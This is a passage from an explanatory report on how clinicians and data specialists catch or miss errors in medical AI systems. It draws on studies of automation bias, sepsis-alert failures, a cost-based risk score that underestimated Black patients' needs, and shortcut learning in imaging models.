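It can therefore be better to add a weaker reviewer with different information than a stronger one who resembles the first. A second radiologist looks at the same faint bleed on the same scan, while a nurse may have noticed that the patient is confused. If two similar reviewers each miss 40% of the errors, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. If the second reviewer misses 60% but does so independently of the first, both miss 24%. Two pilots in a cockpit share their instruments and much of their training, and researchers have tested whether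 the second catches what the first misses.

Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of the correct outputs, together they will flag 19%.

It is easy to assume, without noticing, that two overseers' errors are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person who misses 20% of hazards works with an AI that misses 40%, and calculates that together they will miss only 8%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss about 18%, nearly as many as the person alone.

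People and AI systems seem to make somewhat different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. AI reviewers' mistakes can be much more alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models judging how pairs of sentences relate were worth only about two independent votes, because they made so many of the same mistakes.

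When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between two parties' errors can double how often both are wrong on the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases, a language model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but if the errors were independent, both would be wrong in just 0.71% of cases.

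Neither reviewer could discover such an overlap from their own work. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure it before they adopt a model, and reject a pairing if joint errors are more than 20% above the number expected if errors were independent. This test needs a lot of data. With the error rates in their example, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing with enough certainty that a pair with independent errors meets this limit. An audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance.

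A reviewer can also lose independence by seeing the other's answer. In 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

### What to expect from each group

These calculations suggest that operators should be better at detecting errors in individual cases. They often have evidence that the AI lacks, they need only one case, and they can act before the error does harm. Failures such as dataset shift show only across many cases, so people with pooled data should be better at detecting them. Those people will often be ML specialists, but a senior doctor with a large enough audit could find the same failures.

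Operators lose their advantage if they have no independent evidence or do not examine it. Pooled data has a different weakness, which is that errors are measured against whatever outcome the organisation has recorded. If a health risk score predicts spending and the monitoring team also checks it against spending, someone who knows the subject has to point out that spending is the wrong target.

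## Which AI errors do clinicians catch, and which do they miss?

Clinicians catch some AI errors that clash with what they can see or already know about a patient. They also accept many wrong answers, including some they would have avoided without the AI. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often clinicians follow an error. This is much harder to measure on a ward, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. However, clinicians on a ward know more about the patient than a test case includes.

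### A heart-sound system that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with an AI system also giving its answer. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as a further clue that something was wrong.

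Participants' final answers were 81% correct for the first ten sounds and 58% correct for the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline, though the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, but participants still got more than half of them right. However, they would have done better without it. Half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and these first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment. From the eleventh sound onwards, participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than these first answers. During the first ten sounds, when the AI was reliable, participants did worse than the AI alone. Schlicker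 and colleagues argue that anyone setting up oversight should define success in advance, as beating the AI or at least doing no worse than an unaided doctor.

Ten wrong answers in a row is the largest possible decline, so it should have been easier to notice than most. However, participants could judge the system only against their own hearing, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as three out of five. Eighteen were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no difference to the results, but 11 people are too few to rule out an effect. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult. On the other hand, they had no ward to run while they listened, and a real system might decline more slowly or irregularly, which would be harder to notice.

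### Does it help to judge the case first?

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is cognitive forcing, which means designing the work so that people have to think for themselves, for example by having a doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The heart-sound experiment tested this idea by having some participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, and it did not help. For the last ten sounds, their final answers were 52% correct, close to chance, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

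The participants' ratings suggest a reason. As the AI got worse, the people who judged first became less confident in their first answers, even though these were as accurate as before. Their confidence began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to wrongly doubt themselves rather than the system.

Deferring to the AI would have been reasonable if its advertised accuracy had still been true. Suppose that a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2%. The AI is therefore right in about 86% of their disagreements, so a doctor who believes the advertised figure should usually defer. An out-of-date figure can thus lead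 even a careful doctor to abandon a right answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own, using a system that was working normally. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with the system, which was built on the language model GPT-4. Once both analyses were complete, the system compared them and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored an average of 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors with only conventional reference sources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points.

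For the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged the case first. Among the doctors who judged first, seeing the AI's analysis afterwards raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, or about 8% of the cases. So judging first may even lead to worse decisions when the AI is good, and the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first when the AI was bad.

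A doctor's first answers could still be useful to someone else. If a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and an AI system with independent errors is right about 90%, they will agree on 74% of the sounds. If the AI starts getting every sound wrong, agreement will fall to 20%. A data specialist who compared doctors' first answers with the AI's could see that fall without knowing who was right about any patient. The fall would be smaller in the doctors' final answers, because many doctors would have changed their answers to match the AI's.

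### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how radiologists' experience affects their response to wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

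| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that saw only those cases would not learn which of its radiologists could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the effect of wrong suggestions on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

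The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions so that they could decide which would be wrong and measure how radiologists with different amounts of experience respond to errors. The simulation can't show how often such mistakes happen in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images, far more often than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than a real model's errors. The high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the problem, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

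All 50 images came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, compared radiologists' readings with and without AI. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities on a set of chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported that these X-rays were normal, the same radiologists missed 20.7% to 33.0%. They raised false alarms on 51.4% of the normal X-rays without AI, which suggests that these images were difficult. Incorrect AI results increased that to 80.5% to 86.0%.

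An AI system can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its readers did this work professionally. Missed cancers are hard to catch because there is no mark to check, so readers have to search the rest of the image as carefully as they would have without the AI.

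### A biased model with its bias on display

Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested whether clinicians could recognise a shortcut if the system showed them what its output was based on. In their randomised trial in *JAMA*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

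Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old person's low bone density.

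Without AI, clinicians were 73% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with a heat map. The difference of about two points that heat maps made with the biased models could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error also allows for a benefit of up to seven points. Heat maps may therefore help a little, but they clearly did not stop the biased models from lowering accuracy.

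A clinician could, in principle, have suspected a shortcut from the heat map of a single X-ray, but only if they realised that colour on the bones meant the model might be responding to age. Jabbour noted that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. An engineer who had seen other models learn shortcuts would probably find the same heat map more alarming.

Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which looked at explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. Explanations such as heat maps, similar examples or confidence scores helped in 38 of the 53, but 22 found that some formats demanded more mental effort or encouraged people to rely too much on the system. Most of the 140 studies reported benefits from working with AI, usually measured by short-term performance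 on a task. A tool can improve average performance and still lead clinicians into errors when it is wrong.

### Is wrong advice from an AI different from other wrong advice?

Language models answer in fluent prose, which could make their errors more persuasive. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and that the physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

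The course did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias, and the trial cannot show whether it helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained comparison group. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. Sánchez also notes that none of the studies he reviewed directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

Wrong advice from a person may do as much harm as wrong advice from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label didn't significantly affect the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but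 followed it just as often. So a hospital can't assume that staff who express doubts about an AI system will resist its errors.

If people follow misleading advice whatever its source, teaching them about AI may be less useful than changing when and how they receive advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues suggest providing AI advice only on request. They observe that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for an opinion, whereas software may show its advice before the doctor has looked. The physicians in Qazi's study had to request the advice, but its errors still affected them.

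A widely used AI model that is wrong about a rare disease may also mislead doctors in many hospitals, whereas a colleague with the same misunderstanding may mislead only a few. The misled doctors' agreement with one another could then look like confirmation.

Doctors may be more sceptical in real consultations than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals from primary care to specialists, examined whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the result does not show that they would have caught an error.

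### What clinicians catch because they know the patient

The clinicians in these experiments could not examine a patient. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, could do so when his hospital's computer system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but Scientific American reports that Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter. Patients whose kidneys have failed can't easily get rid of extra fluid, so the standard treatment could have harmed her. According to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, and the plan changed only after a nearby physician intervened.

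The alert may have been right about the sepsis, but Hart had found a danger in the treatment that the hospital had tied to the alert. Someone who later compared the alerts with the final diagnoses might have counted this one as a success.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override. Such a rule protects patients from a nurse's mistaken override, but an error that a nurse catches still reaches the patient if no physician is available or willing to listen.

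Clinicians believe that contact with patients gives them an advantage. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare workers' views, nurses and doctors mentioned their expertise, their intuition and the visible cues at the bedside. The design of CONCERN, an early-warning system that Casey (2025) describes in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, offers some support for this belief. CONCERN uses patterns in how nurses document their care to identify patients at risk. That can work only if nurses' record-keeping changes when they are worried about a patient, and if their worries are often justified.

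But adding a nurse's judgement to a model's prediction does not always improve it. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover and colleagues, 2025), triage nurses at six hospitals predicted which emergency patients would need admission. A summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the nurses' accuracy as 81.6% and the model's as 85.4%. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no better than using the model alone.

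This result is compatible with Hart's experience, because a nurse who prevents one serious mistake in a thousand patients will hardly change average accuracy, and predicting admission is a different task from recognising an unsafe treatment. But the result suggests that operators should not replace a model's routine predictions just because they have met the patient. Their information is most valuable when they can point to a specific fact that the system lacks or has processed incorrectly.

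### Were the overrides right?

Stories such as Hart's and Beebe's tend to reach the press when a nurse had good reason to object. To know how reliable nurses' objections are, a hospital would also have to count the times a nurse was confident and wrong. Override records are not enough for this count, because a record that someone rejected an alert does not show whether the alert was correct.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a hospital system sent its sepsis alerts to emergency nurses, who decided which to escalate to a physician and passed on about 55%. The alerts went to nurses partly because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor might have 15 to 20 patients and not see an alert in time. Patients whose alerts went to a physician were more likely to receive antibiotics promptly, and deaths from sepsis fell after the hospital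 system introduced the model.

The arrangement clearly used the nurses' judgement, but the 55% figure does not measure how good that judgement was. The 45% of alerts that the nurses held back may all have been false alarms, or some may have been for patients with sepsis. Escalation also may not have caused the faster treatment, since a patient who looks very ill is more likely both to worry a nurse and to receive antibiotics quickly.

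In 2023, staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. That low rate may be reasonable, because an independent evaluation of the model found that only about 12% of its alerts were correct. If both figures applied to the same hospital, then out of 1,000 alerts, 120 would be correct and staff would acknowledge 130. If staff chose perfectly, they would acknowledge all 120 correct alerts and only ten false ones. If they chose at random, they would acknowledge about 16 correct alerts and miss the other 104. The acknowledgement rate would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how well staff distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

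Clinicians may also override AI alerts because of fatigue. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classified 26.8% of them as tending to trust AI too much, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant. Of the factors it examined, alert fatigue was most strongly associated with intending to override alerts. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, and it cannot establish what caused them. If alert fatigue does make nurses more likely to dismiss alerts, they will dismiss some correct ones.

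Sánchez recommends studying override rates only alongside clinical audits, and recording why clinicians accept or reject each recommendation. An override rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or that the model is accurate and the cases are simple. A senior clinician could review a random sample of alerts, including both those that staff followed and those they rejected. The hospital could then estimate its overseers' hit rate and false-alarm rate. A recorded reason such as "dialysis patient" would also help the system's maintainers far more than a record showing only that a nurse overrode it.

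### What does experience protect against?

People who know a subject well are somewhat better at catching case-level errors. In the experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 138 of the participants were radiologists and 127 were doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong diagnosis both times and 28% accepted it both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected it both times and 42% accepted it both times. The radiologists therefore got about half of these cases right and the other doctors about 38%.

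Two cases per person are too few to tell whether some radiologists are gullible and others are not, and so whether hospitals should choose the more critical ones as overseers. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter of them would resist both and a quarter would resist neither, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

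Less experienced clinicians can also gain more from correct advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors only correct advice in a later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points, bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved less, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

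Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, studied how emergency doctors in Turkey responded to correct AI alerts about collapsed lungs. In 62% of cases where the doctors had overlooked a hard-to-see collapse, an alert led them to say they would order a CT scan. Teaching doctors to distrust the AI might cause them to miss more of these collapses, so hospitals need to help them tell good advice from bad.

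A small study by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When an AI tool suggested the wrong answer about whether a child was autistic, the trainees were never right, while the trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The reported percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the result fits the pattern in mammography and chest X-rays but adds little evidence for it.

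Clinicians' skills may also fade if they stop using them. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the tool did cause it, clinicians who rely on AI would gradually lose the independent judgement they need to oversee it.

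Experience seems to help most when the AI's output conflicts with a fact that the clinician can see and knows how to interpret, as when an emergency nurse notices a dialysis catheter. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, but the reasoning is strong, because the clinician has information that the system did not use. Experience gives only partial protection when the clinician must judge an ambiguous image that the AI has also analysed. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly, and professional screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

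There is no good evidence that experience helps clinicians notice a model's shortcuts or a gradual loss of accuracy. The trials of the biased models and the failing heart-sound system were not designed to compare novices with veterans, so they may have missed a benefit. But examining patients gives doctors little practice in noticing that a model overestimates pneumonia in everyone over 80, or that its outputs match its users' judgments less often than they did last month.

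## Which clinical AI failures do data specialists and hospital monitoring catch?

Researchers have compared the records of thousands of patients and found serious faults in medical AI systems that hospitals were using every day. A sepsis model missed most cases of sepsis, and a risk score understated how ill Black patients were. Finding these faults took medical knowledge as well as a lot of data, because someone had to decide which outcome to compare the predictions with.

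### A sepsis model that missed most cases

The sepsis model that Michigan switched off during the pandemic comes from Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of patient-record software. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

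In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

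*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide to AI for clinicians, notes that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. In round numbers, the model flagged 900 of the 2,700 stays with sepsis and 6,000 stays without it.

Epic disputed the study, and the two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The researchers also excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Including those scores could make the model look more accurate than it is, because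 by then the record may show tests and treatments that a doctor ordered because they suspected sepsis.

A data scientist who accepted the billing codes could have repeated Epic's evaluation and found nothing wrong. The Michigan team included doctors and registered nurses, who know when sepsis begins in a patient and when a warning would come too late to help.

The results appeared in June 2021, more than two years after some of the hospital stays in the study. In the meantime, Michigan's nurses had complained about the number of alerts, but the missed cases were harder for them to notice because a nurse treating a patient for sepsis has little reason to check whether the model raised an alert.

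In a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The nurse who rejected a sepsis alert because her patient had leukaemia may have noticed in one patient the weakness that the study found across hospitals. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which of the three factors matters most.

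Newer sepsis systems may perform better. *Clinical Domain*, an online overview of medical AI, describes the Cleveland Clinic's 2025 expansion of a system made by Bayesian Health. The clinic reported that the system identified 46% more sepsis cases than its older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts, across more than 760,000 patient encounters. *Clinical Domain* credits thorough local testing before launch and continued monitoring afterwards. These are the clinic's own figures, and the improvements depend on how bad the older tools were. The alerts also came 5.7 hours before antibiotic treatment, but that doesn't show how often a doctor already suspected sepsis.

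### More alerts from fewer patients

When Michigan's nurses complained in April 2020, they could speak only for their own wards. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* later counted the Epic model's alerts across four health systems. From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

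Part of the increase is to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients arriving, more false alarms or both.

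The study did not test the model's accuracy, so it can't show which. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors include the chair of the Michigan committee that switched the model off, had already called the alerts spurious, arguing that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever, but a count of alerts can't confirm it. Even accurate alerts might not have helped, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

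Routinely tracking the share of patients with an alert could have given an earlier warning. In the two months before the first COVID-19 cases, that share stayed at 9% or 10%. It reached 11% one week after the first cases and 15% after two weeks. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. A data analyst watching this figure might have noticed the problem a week or two sooner, but could not have told from it alone how much of the nurses' time the alerts were taking.

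### A score that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra help in managing their care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for future health needs. But care for Black patients had cost less than care for equally ill white patients, largely because of unequal access, as Abdelqader and colleagues explain. The score therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

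Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records from a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs, so the score worked as its developers intended. But the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic referral to extra help, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

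Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had measures of patients' health as well as their costs, and recognised that health was what mattered for the programme.

Doctors had some say in who entered the programme, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. In a survey of 941 academic physicians, *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 62% were concerned that AI could replicate human biases. But even a doctor with this concern would need to compare patients on the list with equally ill patients who were not on it to see who was missing.

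When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. Other models avoid cost altogether. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes one at the University of California, Davis, that predicts whether patients will have an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit within 12 months. The university's researchers compared predicted with actual visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. The comparison should reveal whether the model underestimates any group's visits, but it could still miss people who need hospital care and don't get it, because visits, like medical costs, depend partly on access to care.

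### Models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

Specialists have also found shortcuts in models that read medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from different hospitals. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model that recognised where each image came from could therefore reach an AUC of 0.86 by giving every Mount Sinai image a high score and every other image a low one, without using any information about the lungs.

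The researchers showed that a model could identify the hospital almost perfectly. According to the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, even models trained on images from several hospitals did worse at a new hospital with a different rate of pneumonia. If the researchers had tested the models only on more images from the original hospitals, the shortcut would have kept working and the models would have looked excellent.

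Comparing matched cases can also expose a shortcut. The hip-fracture model mentioned earlier received only X-rays, but it had learned to detect the scanner's model and brand and even the date of the doctor's order. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in these respects, the model's performance dropped significantly. To run this test, someone has to suspect the scanner and have a record of which one took each image.

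In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found similar shortcuts in models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models' accuracy fell sharply on images from other hospitals. The researchers then examined which parts of the image influenced the models, and these included text markers at the edge and the position of the patient's shoulders. Any radiologist would know that a marker is not a sign of disease, but could not tell from the model's answer alone that it had used one.

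These were tests of research models, so no doctors had relied on them and missed the problem. The results show what specialists can find before launch if they have images from more than one hospital.

### Dividing the search for dataset shift

Finlayson and colleagues set out their division of work between a hospital's AI governance committee and its frontline clinicians in a table in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The table contains 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour, and nearly all of them come with separate tasks for the two groups. Three of its rows, slightly simplified, read as follows:

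| What has changed | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| The software for patient records | Check before the switch that the right data will reach the model, then monitor its inputs and outputs | Report data that the update has mixed up, and models that seem to behave differently |
| The kinds of patients | Monitor the patient population and identify groups for whom the model is less accurate | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees, and ask whether anyone has tested the model on such patients |
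| Clinical practice | Find out about major changes from hospital leaders and departments, and use automated monitoring | Report subtle changes that could affect the model |

The committee is better placed to catch failures caused by changes in the records software. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when a hospital replaced its data system. The new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently, which destroyed relationships the model relied on. A doctor would still have seen a normal blood pressure reading on the screen. A data specialist who knew the date of the switch could compare the model's inputs before and after it. Researchers solved the problem by modifying the inputs.

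A new group of patients may be obvious to both the committee and doctors. If a city hospital takes over rural clinics, the committee can see from the records that the population has changed. A doctor may notice a smaller change first, such as several visitors from another country. It is reasonable to ask doctors only to notice that patients are unusual, not to judge whether the model is wrong about them, because doctors see too few cases to measure its accuracy.

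Changes in clinical practice can be hardest for a data specialist to interpret. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the time at which a doctor ordered a test mattered more to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. An unusual order can mean that the doctor is worried. If the hospital then adds the test to a standard set for every new patient, the model may overestimate everyone's risk. A data specialist would see that the number of tests had risen, and could learn the reason from the doctors and nurses.

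Dermatologists have a similar advantage with skin images. Some doctors draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before surgery, and someone who had never worked in a skin clinic might not think to test whether these marks affect an AI system. Researchers photographed the same moles with and without the marks and found that a commercial melanoma detector's specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) differed by up to 40%.

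Other tasks in the table are less realistic. One is for clinicians to report models that overestimate or underestimate risk in particular seasons, but most clinicians see far too few cases to notice this. Another is for them to watch for their own cognitive biases, but the doctors who listened to heart sounds mostly failed to notice a system that had become wrong every time. The committee's task of automatically checking whether staff rely on the system too much or too little seems more promising for that problem.

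The table lists recommendations, and Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether hospitals that follow them catch more failures. They add that the committee must make reporting easy and tell clinicians what became of their reports. Otherwise, clinicians may stop sending them.

### What specialists miss on their own

Some failures look like successes in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

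The pattern in the data was real. Clinicians explained that patients with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. A hospital that followed the model and sent these patients home would have denied them the treatment that made them appear low-risk.

More data from the same hospitals, or from any others that treated asthma patients the same way, would only have confirmed the rule. This makes the failure harder to find than a shortcut based on a scanner. Monitoring could have exposed it after launch, but only once patients with asthma had begun to die at home.

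The clinicians also needed the ML researchers, because they could object to the rule only once it appeared in a model that people could read. The most accurate model, a neural network, might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it, so the researchers chose a simpler, less accurate model for use with patients. Caruana and colleagues later used generalised additive models, which show each factor's contribution, to get more of the accuracy while keeping such rules visible.

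In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation tools could let ML specialists find these problems without a doctor. They trained image models to rely on false cues, then checked whether three types of explanation would reveal those cues to someone who did not know what to look for. The first type highlighted influential parts of an image, the second measured the model's use of chosen concepts, and the third identified the training examples that had most affected an answer.

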